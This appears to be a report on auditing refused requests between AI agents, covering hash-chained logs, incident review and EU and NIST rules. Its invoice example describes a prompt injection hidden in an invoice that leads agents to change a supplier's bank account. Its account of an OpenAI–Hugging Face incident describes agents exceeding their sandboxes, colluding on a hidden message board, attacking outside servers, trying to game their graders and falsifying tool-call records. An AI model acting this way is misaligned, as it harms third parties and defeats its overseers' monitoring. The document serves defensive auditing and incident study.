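The main objection is that few reports would concern an attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, receivers refused 500 requests a day, of which five were hostile. If every refusal led to a report, only 1% of reports would concern an attack. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Using a model to choose which refusals to report would reduce the number, but the model would have the same base-rate problem as any other detector. An attacker could also provoke reports against an uncompromised agent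 to get it paused, and a compromised receiver could fabricate reports.

A sensible compromise is to let the agent add a warning and a short comment to the log record, but leave the decision about alerting someone to fixed rules. The rules could trigger an alert immediately for operations that no agent has reason to request, such as a change of bank account, and otherwise only when the counts reach a threshold. Whoever responds should read the software's record before the agent's comment. Before relying on these warnings for anything more, the company should measure how often its own agents raise false ones.

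### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its records since the software wrote them. It is complete if it contains a record of every request it is supposed to cover. A log can have one property without the other. If the gateway was switched off for an hour, the remaining records may all be intact, but the log is incomplete. If someone changes "refused" to "granted" in one record, the log is still complete but has lost its integrity. A log with both properties can still contain false records, because a record may have been wrong when it was written.

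Access rules are the first protection. Agents and their tools should not be able to change or delete records, and the logging software should only be able to add them. Surapani and colleagues explain that an attacker who took over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. They also note that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

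The store's administrator account can still be compromised. A hash chain makes most later changes to the log detectable. This method predates AI agents. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) and *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) are standard references for ordinary computer logs.

### A hash chain of four records

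A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short digest. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest. In a hash chain, the digest dᵢ of record rᵢ also covers the digest of the record before it:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here are four records from the payments log, with invented digests that are much shorter than real ones:

| Record | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
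|---|---|---|---|
| 48212 | Look up an order, granted | 07bd | 3fa2 |
| 48213 | Change a bank account, refused | 3fa2 | 91c4 |
| 48214 | Look up an order, granted | 91c4 | c05e |
| 48215 | Look up an order, granted | c05e | 6d18 |

If someone changes the second record to "Look up an order, granted", an auditor who recalculates its digest gets 5b07 instead of 91c4. Record 48214 still contains 91c4, so the auditor knows that an earlier record has changed. The auditor can't recover the original text from the chain, so the company also needs a copy of the log in another place.

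A more careful intruder would recalculate every digest from the altered record onwards. The chain would then end in a different digest, say e2f9, but it would be consistent again, so an auditor who had only the log would not notice the change.

Deleting records from the end of the log is simpler still. If someone deletes the last three records, record 48212 remains as a valid chain of one. The deletion would be detectable only if the logging software later added a record containing the old digest 6d18.

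Publishing the latest digest elsewhere fixes both weaknesses. If the company had sent "48215, 6d18" to an outside auditor before the intruder arrived, the auditor could detect either change, because a recalculated chain would end in e2f9 and a shortened one would stop before record 48215. Nobody can reconstruct the records from the digest, so sharing it reveals little.

An intruder can still tamper with records written since the last digest was published. If the invoice company's agents made 10,000 requests a day and the company published a digest every hour, an intruder could remove up to about 420 records without causing a mismatch. Publishing more often reduces that number. The software should also publish a digest when there has been no traffic, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a quiet hour from an hour of deleted records.

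### Systems built for agents

Shah and Kathrotia describe two recent systems that apply these methods to agents. The Agent Flight Recorder links each action into a hash chain and groups the records in Merkle trees, which repeatedly combine digests in pairs until a single digest covers the whole batch. The system can publish that digest on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and forks, in which someone keeps two versions of the log to show to different people. Each record added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so 10,000 records would add roughly half a second.

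The other system, AEGIS, intercepts tool calls before they run, holds risky ones for a person's approval and signs each decision in a hash-chained log. Checking the content of a typical call takes about 8 milliseconds, much longer than the chaining, but few users would notice the delay.

Both systems concentrate on tool calls. The payments agent called no tool when it refused the bank account change, so a log of tool calls would not include that request. A company would have to add the same protection where agents receive each other's messages.

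### Comparing records from both sides

A hash chain cannot reveal a request that nobody logged in the first place. Comparing two logs sometimes can. Suppose that the software on the reader's side lists 14 requests sent to the payments agent one morning, and the software on the payments side lists 13 received. There are several possible explanations for the missing request:

- The network lost the message, or it was still on its way when the count ended.
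- The gateway refused it before it reached the payments agent.
- The payments side received it but failed to log it.
- Someone deleted the record.
- The entry on the reader's side is false.

If the gateway's own log shows that it passed on all 14 requests, the problem lies between the gateway and the payments log. If the log shows that it passed on 13 and refused one, nothing is wrong.

The company should compare the message identifiers in the caller's and receiver's logs, not only the totals, because two logs can have the same number of entries but list different requests. For example, if each log lists 14 requests and only 13 match, each is missing one request that the other contains.

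A request that appears only in the receiver's log is usually more worrying than one that appears only in the caller's. Either the caller sent it by a route that its logging software doesn't cover, or another program used the caller's credential. The company should look into such a case immediately, even if the request was harmless.

The comparison works best when different people administer the two logs, because one administrator with access to both could delete the same request from each. It also helps to wait briefly before comparing, since messages still in transit would otherwise show up as gaps every day.

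### Agents of two organisations

Agents increasingly make requests of agents that belong to other companies, and neither side can read the other's log. Surapani and colleagues assessed how well three typical arrangements support tamper-resistant auditing. They rated Amazon's agent platform "substantial" and MCP within one company "partial". They rated an A2A workflow across two companies "none" because nothing connects the two companies' records. They constructed the A2A example themselves because they found no documented one in the literature they reviewed.

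Suppose the invoice company's reader may also ask a supplier's agent about delivery dates, and the invoice company's log shows 14 requests sent while the supplier's log shows 13 received. The companies could find the missing request by exchanging lists of message identifiers, which both already have, without showing each other anything else. A stronger method is for the supplier's software to return a signed receipt for each message, with its identifier, digest and time of arrival. The invoice company would notice the missing receipt the same day, and the supplier could not later deny receiving the other 13 requests. But the invoice company could not tell from a missing receipt whether the message was lost or the supplier withheld the receipt.

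A Merkle tree would also let the supplier prove to the invoice company that a day's log contained a particular record, without showing the rest. The supplier would need to have given the invoice company the log's top digest beforehand. For a log of 10,000 records, the proof would need only about 14 other digests.

Surapani and colleagues describe two designs that go further. In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, each agent adds a signed step to a chain that begins with a person's authorisation. The supplier could verify the signatures with the issuer's public key and a session identifier, without access to the invoice company's systems. BlockA2A anchors records in a shared ledger, so that no single company has custody of the evidence. Surapani and colleagues add that this doesn't solve the problem of matching one company's records with another's. The companies may also use different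 names for the same decision, such as "not delegated" and "forbidden".

Shared identifiers can reveal business information. a2a-testbed advises a careful privacy review before organisations share correlation identifiers. An identifier such as "invoice-run-0412" would let a supplier estimate how many invoices the company processes. The company can avoid this by using random identifiers that differ for each partner.

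### Remaining weaknesses

Shah and Kathrotia leave two problems open in their design. One is that agents may communicate through channels nobody logs. Chaining and signatures can't help with this, and comparing logs helps only if the request appears in one of them. A company can reduce the number of these channels by blocking all connections between agents except those through the gateway and by giving agents as few shared places to write as their work allows, but it can't easily prove that none remain.

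The other is flooding, in which an agent produces so many records that the important ones get lost. Either an attacker or a faulty program can cause it. The main difficulty is usually reviewing the records rather than storing them, because each one is small but no security team could read a million extra. The obvious defence is to limit how many requests each caller may make. The software can also merge identical refusals into one record with a count, and keep separate log space for sensitive operations. If it still has to drop records, it should log how many it dropped and from which callers, so that readers know the log is incomplete.

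Shah and Kathrotia also don't try to protect against an operator who can rewrite the store. The invoice company, for example, might want to hide a serious failure from a customer. Digests held by an outsider would prevent it from changing old records unnoticed, but it could still instruct its software not to write certain records, and the resulting chain would show no flaw. Only records outside the company's control, such as a supplier's receipts or a bank's log of payments, could expose the omission.

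## How logs are used in incident review

The payments agent refuses another agent's request to change a supplier's bank account at 9:14 on a Tuesday morning. Under the company's rules, the refusal triggers an immediate alert to the security team, because no agent has a reason to ask for such a change. The next supplier payments go out on Friday, so the team has about three days to find out how far the attack has got.

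### Triage and preserving evidence

The security officer on duty first decides how urgent the case is. The refused request did no harm, but the officer treats the case as urgent because the reader agent is still opening invoices.

Switching the reader off might erase its context, which contains the hidden text and everything else it read that morning. The officer therefore suspends copy 3 of the reader and saves its context and reasoning before taking it out of service. If money were leaving the company at that moment, the officer would stop the agent first, even if that meant losing some evidence. The officer must also remove the invoice from the queue, because the orchestrator would otherwise send it to a new copy of the reader.

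Next, the officer stops the automatic deletion of records. Debugging traces are the most urgent because the company keeps them for only a few days. The officer copies the logs of all three agents, the gateway and the email server to a separate store, and checks the audit log against the last digest the company sent to its outside auditor.

### Rebuilding the timeline and the delegation chain

The correlation identifier, invoice-run-0412, brings together the records from each system:

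| Time (UTC) | Event | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Invoice 0412 arrives from an outside address | Email server |
| 09:13 | The orchestrator gives the invoice to copy 3 of the reader, for clerk A-17 | Orchestrator |
| 09:14 | The reader asks for a change of bank account, and the payments agent refuses | Gateway and payments log |
| 09:16 | The reader returns the invoice figures, with a note that the supplier's bank details are out of date | Reader's software |
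| 09:21 | The orchestrator asks the payments agent to correct the bank details, and the payments agent refuses | Gateway and payments log |

Both requests to change the bank details list clerk A-17 as the principal, so the officer phones the clerk. The clerk confirms asking only to have the invoice matched to its order.

The attacker does not appear in the delegation chain, because the chain shows whose authority the agents were using and nobody delegated authority to the attacker. Only the reader agent's record of its inputs connects the two requests to the invoice.

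### Other recipients and granted requests

The officer now has to find every agent that received the same request and every invoice that could have caused it. The officer searches for the keyed hash of the new account number and finds only the two refusals in the timeline. The officer then searches stored invoices for the hidden text and finds one invoice still in the queue and another that copy 1 of the reader processed on Monday afternoon.

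No refusal followed Monday's invoice, but the accounting system's own list of changes shows a new bank account for supplier 1840 at 16:52 that day, with no approval from the accounts staff. An officer who worked only from refusals would not see this change and might conclude that copy 1 had ignored the text.

The payments log shows that the payments agent granted copy 1 a look-up in that minute. The log didn't keep the text of ordinary look-ups, but the officer had saved Monday's debugging trace in time, and it includes the message: "Please make sure the supplier's record matches this invoice before payment." The model that classifies messages classified this as a request to compare the record with the invoice, so the fixed rule allowed it. The payments agent's model then interpreted it as a request to replace the details. The search for the hash missed the message because it contained no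 account number.

The review found the harmful request by working back from its effect. For any important operation, the officer should compare the list of actual changes with the list of approved ones, regardless of what the agents logged about the requests.

### Containment, notification and correction

The accounts staff restore the old bank account and hold Friday's payment to any supplier whose details changed after the first invoice with hidden text arrived. They call supplier 1840 on the number already on file to confirm its details, since the number on the invoice may belong to the attacker. The officer replaces the credentials of every copy of the reader and blocks the sender. Until the review ends, a clerk confirms each of the reader's requests.

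The officer then tells the head of accounts, both suppliers and the bank that holds the attacker's account. The law may also require a report to a regulator by a deadline, so somebody has to check for this requirement on the first day.

Rule 12 was correct as written, but it failed on Monday because it depended on a model's reading of the message, and the payments agent could change bank accounts no matter who asked. The company therefore gives the payments agent a separate credential for the reader's requests, which only allows it to read purchase orders. A model may still misread a message, but the accounting system will then reject any change to a bank account. Engineers replay both messages in a test copy of the system and check that ordinary look-ups still work.

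The officer closes the case once the team has accounted for every invoice with the hidden text, every recent change of bank account has a genuine approval, and the new policy version has passed its tests. The officer also labels the alert as a real attack. With enough such labels, the company could measure its own refusal rates for healthy and compromised agents.

### Classifying the causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for finding the causes of such a case. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes. Theirs has three categories:

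| Category | What it covers | In the invoice case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and design choices that are the same in every use | The reader's software passed invisible text to the model, and the payments agent had one credential for everything | Software versions and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | An outside invoice contained an instruction | The invoice and the record of the reader's inputs |
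| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The reader took the text for an instruction, and the payments agent took a comparison for a replacement | The models' reasoning and outputs |

"Cognitive" here describes visible mistakes and makes no claim that a model thinks as people do.

The categories help because each suggests a different correction. Engineers can strip invisible text from invoices, the security team can filter email, and the developer can train the model to resist embedded instructions. A company that stopped at the first cause it found would probably make only one of these corrections.

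Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate incident review without logs. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from public information whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations need different fixes, and an investigator would need the model's inputs and reasoning to determine which is correct.

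The framework also covers hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Tuesday's refused request was a hazard. Monday's change was on its way to becoming an incident, and the company found it only by investigating the hazard. The aviation industry has long collected near-miss reports for the same reason.

### What to report and how long to keep it

An incident report often goes to people outside the company, so Ezell and colleagues separate what it should include from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report should include the exact model and system version, details of the tools, and a redacted version of the activity log. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. For tools, it should also keep the actions an agent attempted, any errors and their causes, how the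 agent got access, and the tool's state before and after.

These lists do not mention requests from one agent that another agent refuses. The payments agent attempted no tool action on Tuesday, so a company that followed the advice on tools exactly could miss the refusal. The company should add such refusals to the list.

They recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period when something needs investigation. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. They suggest a longer default period where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. The invoice system belongs in this group.

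Extending the retention period for logs helps only if somebody notices the problem before the default period ends. In the largest case so far, the company understood what its agents had done 69 days after the first out-of-scope request that investigators have identified.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Two reports published on 26 August 2026 describe this case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports what three outside investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

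OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal store called Artifactory. All the agents used the same store with shared credentials, and the store did not separate their activity.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The request was out of scope because nobody had authorised the channel. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

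OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network probing, which responders traced to a security test called ExploitGym. They also linked it to the use of the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
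| 4–5 July | The store failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the flaw |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of the store's accounts | OpenAI began to stop the test the same day |

The response in early July was quick by ordinary security standards. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credentials from new work, and reported the flaw to the store's maker on 6 July. It restarted its security tests the next day. OpenAI had dealt with the flaw, but the agents still tended to look for others. By 8 July they had reached the internet again and found a new way to leave messages.

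This second board grew much faster. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw, and according to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

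Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass without solving the task. They believed the scoring software would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and thought Hugging Face might hold information about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### How agents answered each other

Wijk and colleagues classified about 19,000 of the messages as questions or requests. Agents usually answered helpfully, even when this didn't help with their own task. When a newcomer with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's notes, the founder sent everything it had because the newcomer had a larger budget left.

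The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. Although it had no authority over any of them, the agents had formed delegation chains in which no human principal had approved the work.

Some requests put pressure on agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the other agents. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then decided to go ahead for the sake of fairness and the value to the group.

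Agents occasionally refused. One asked the board for consent to email a researcher from a compromised account and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first accepted the veto. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack joined it, and many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

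Instructions from other agents explain only part of this. Software classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found a direct assignment or a division of labour in 25 cases, a wish to help other agents in 21, and interest in the scoring software in 97. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found no agents that reported another agent to a person, and only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no user or other person to tell. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them. The search relied on a model and may have missed cases, but it gives little reason to count on agents to report each other unless someone has given them a way to do so.

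### What the investigators could reconstruct

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This set turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

The same choice arises in the invoice case. A search for requests that resemble the known attack will miss agents whose part in it looked different. A search for every agent that used the same channel or read the same document returns more harmless records but is much less likely to miss an important one.

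With the larger set, the investigators used a model to search for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. The model found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for six more. The investigators estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Several gaps remained:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.
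- Some sandboxes had reset themselves, which erased part of the agents' recent history.
- Agents also communicated in other places, which the copy of the board did not include.
- A large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

Wijk and colleagues also found falsified records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy, and Wijk and colleagues had not read OpenAI's report before publication. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

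Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to point out that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

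The reviewers were not fully independent of OpenAI. They agreed on the questions and dates with the company, which could also remove confidential information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Tracing a message to its writer is easier than deciding which step caused a failure. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains logs of groups of agents that failed at a task and tests whether a method can identify the agent and step responsible. An early method identified the correct step in 14.2% of cases.

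Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between 14.2% and 93% probably has more to do with the difference between the two tasks. The investigators started with the text of a message, and once they had found the action that wrote it, they could confirm the match. Responsibility is harder to confirm, because in the invoice case it could lie with the software that extracted invisible text, the reader that obeyed it, the payments agent that misread the message, or the administrator who gave the payments agent such a broad credential.

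A company can reasonably use a model to find and connect records if somebody checks a sample of the results against the originals. People should decide what caused the incident, treating the model's suggestion as one opinion.

### Recognition and escalation

OpenAI's staff had the information they needed to act two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. By 27 June, responders had connected the network probing to the message board and to a particular test. The leaders responsible for incident response could have stopped the test, but OpenAI writes that in early July they were unaware of the board and did not understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

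The behaviour was difficult to handle partly because it fitted no existing category. Responders know how to treat a software flaw or an outside attacker, but an agent that leaves a note for another agent is neither. In the first note, the agent asked only for a missing file.

The delay looks very different depending on where one starts to count:

| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began to stop the test on 19 July |
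|---|---|
| First note, 12 May | 68 days |
| First alert linked to the board, 27 June | 22 days |
| First message after the store was rebuilt, 8 July | 11 days |
| First command run on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 8 days |
| Final alert, 19 July | 5.5 hours |

By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute contained unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its own cyber tests within an hour.

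Notification was also late. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. The two companies could identify who was responsible only by combining their records.

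OpenAI's monitoring software now examines models' reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

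OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company checked it against an incident it had already studied. An alert also reached responders on 27 June, and they let the test continue. The duty to pause when in doubt is probably the more important change, because responders no longer have to understand a new kind of behaviour before acting on it. The invoice company could adopt the same rule for any request to change a bank account.

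### Limits of the case

The agents in this incident sent their messages through a package store, which treated them as ordinary use. No enforcement point between the agents could have refused their requests, so there were no refusals to log. The incident therefore doesn't show that a log of refused requests would have caught them. A gateway between agents would not have helped either, unless OpenAI had also closed the route through the store.

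The agents were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do, and the model behind most of the attack was a research version that was trained to be persistent and that OpenAI did not intend to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. An ordinary company's agents would probably make such attacks much less often.

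The closest thing to a refused request in OpenAI's timeline came on 6 July, soon after the rebuild, when the store returned errors for three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. Those errors would have been easy to dismiss as a wrong setting in a newly rebuilt system. The first successful connection came about 35 hours later. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused another agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them through the store. These were requests to services, not to other agents, but they also show a caller trying another route after being refused.

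## Rules on logging and who oversees the logs

In June 2026, OpenAI's responders read an alert about the agents' message board and let the test continue. A log leads to oversight only if it is read by someone who knows what to look for and has the authority to stop an agent. The main laws and standards cover keeping logs much more than reading them, and none of those described below specifically requires a company to record refused requests between agents.

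### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components of some products. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The invoice company's system for paying suppliers is probably not high-risk, though a system of agents that ranked its job applicants probably would be.

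Four articles of the EU AI Act are relevant here. The first, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. The article doesn't mention refusals or agents, but a company could reasonably conclude that an out-of-scope request between its hiring agents is a sign of risk and belongs in the log.

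Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, sets the same minimum for deployers. It also requires them to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

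The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. During its investigation, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Saving a suspended agent's context, as the security officer did in the invoice case, fits this rule well.

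A refused request is not a serious incident under the Act, which reserves that term for events that lead to grave results such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The reporting duty therefore does not cover refusals, even though the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and refusals are often the earliest sign of one. The final guidance was due in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July 2026 changes, lists it as unpublished.

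### Dates and enforcement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. It did not postpone Article 73. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, the provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so Article 73 probably has little effect before December 2027.

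If a company starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, appoint outside auditors and order the company to retain data. It can fine a company that supplies incomplete information in reply to a request. A separate customer that only uses such a system remains under its national authority, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries have not yet appointed one.

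The AI Office has five years from an infringement to act, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. If an investigation starts in the second year, the company may already have lawfully deleted the records, and a retention order can preserve only those that remain.

Makers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), whether or not a particular use is high-risk.

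### Standards and guidance

The US standards agency NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Its audit controls predate AI agents but suit the logging of out-of-scope requests fairly well. An organisation chooses which kinds of event to log, and the catalogue gives failed accesses as an example. Each record must include the event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. The organisation also decides how often to review the records and how long to keep them. The payments agent's refusal would count as a failed access, but the controls don't mention requests between AI agents.

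In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, including one for systems of several agents. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. The centre requested comments on how to log agents' actions in a way that resists tampering, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. The paper sets no requirements.

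ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps and use of tools. OWASP's broader advice, in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), is to log everything together with its origin. The slides are on a NIST website but are not a NIST requirement.

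| Rule or guidance | Status | Refused requests | Requests between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Applies from August 2026, with little effect so far | Not named | Not named |
| NIST SP 800-53, audit controls | Required for US federal agencies | Named as "failed accesses" | Not named |
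| NIST overlay for several agents | Proposed in August 2025 | Not named in the proposal | The subject of the overlay |
| NIST cybersecurity centre's paper | Concept paper, February 2026 | Not named | Not named in its audit questions |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft in 2025 | Not named in its stated scope | Not named in its stated scope |
| MITRE ATLAS, telemetry | Voluntary | Not named | Covered only as steps an agent takes |

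Drafts change quickly, so a company should check for a newer version before relying on one. In the meantime, a company that wants these records has to require them in its own policy and in its contracts with agent suppliers.

### Who reads the log

Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action by an agent should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few systems that reliably meet all three conditions. Records help with the first two, but people can challenge an action only if they can see the record and reach someone with the power to correct the decision.

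The invoice company could divide the work as follows:

| Reader | When | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer on duty | Urgent alerts at once, others daily | All structured records, and message text for an open case | Pause any agent |
| Head of accounts | Weekly | Refusals and a sample of grants in the invoice system | Narrow an agent's scope, or ask for it to be widened |
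| Senior management | Monthly, and after any serious case | Summary measures, open cases and changes of scope | Shut down a system or pay for repairs |
| Outside auditor | Quarterly | Published digests, and any records the auditor selects | Report to the board |
| Regulator | After a reportable incident, or on demand | The incident report and whatever the law lets it request | Order corrections or withdraw a system |

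Nobody has tested the proposed frequencies, and they matter less than the division of powers between the officer and the head of accounts. The officer must be able to pause the reader agent without asking the head of accounts, who may be under pressure to get invoices paid. The head of accounts should need the officer's agreement to widen an agent's scope, because widening permissions is the easiest way to get rid of refusals.

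According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a company needs to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next. An organisational chart does not prove that this oversight happens. At the invoice company, a request to change a bank account could trigger an intervention, OpenAI's 30-minute rule could determine when the agent stops, and the case would then go to the head of accounts. The company also needs someone to cover nights and holidays.

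The auditor should choose which records to examine. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for its outside investigators left out most of the relevant activity. METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run the models involved and search their training data.

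The invoice company could provide only part of this access. It has the transcripts and the staff, but the model's maker holds the training data and may withdraw the model before an investigation starts. The company could ask for a contract that requires the maker to give notice before withdrawing the model and to help with investigations, though a small customer may not get either.

### Four measures for management

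Senior managers can't read thousands of records, so they need a few numbers. Four would cover most of what they have to know:

| Measure | Intended meaning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per thousand requests | How often callers ask for things they don't get | It falls if scopes widen or logging breaks |
| Share of refusals reviewed | Whether anybody reads the log | Reviewers may close the easy ones and leave the rest |
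| Time from alert to decision | How quickly the company responds | A quick decision may be wrong |
| Out-of-scope requests found to have been granted | How often the controls fail | A low number may mean that nobody looked |

In the earlier example, 1,000 agents made 10,000 requests a day and receivers refused 500, a rate of 50 per thousand requests. Suppose the rate falls to 30. The agents may have improved, the company may have widened their scopes, the gateway may have stopped recording some refusals, or the traffic may have changed. For example, if the agents began to make 20,000 requests a day and the extra ones were all routine look-ups, the same 500 refusals would give a rate of 25.

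The company can distinguish between these explanations by sending test requests that it knows to be out of scope:

| Explanation | What happens to the test requests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better agents | Receivers refuse them, and the refusals appear in the log | Scopes and traffic are unchanged |
| Wider scopes | Receivers grant some of them | A new policy version lists more permissions |
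| Broken logging | Receivers refuse them, but some refusals are missing from the log | The callers' logs contain more requests than the receivers' |
| More routine traffic | Receivers refuse them, and the refusals appear in the log | The number of refusals is steady while total requests rise |

The tests should use dummy accounts so a mistaken grant does no harm. The security team must be able to identify the tests afterwards and remove them from the counts, but the receiving agents must not recognise them. The tests must also cover permissions the company has changed recently, since testing requests to change a bank account does not measure how agents handle requests for wider access to purchase orders.

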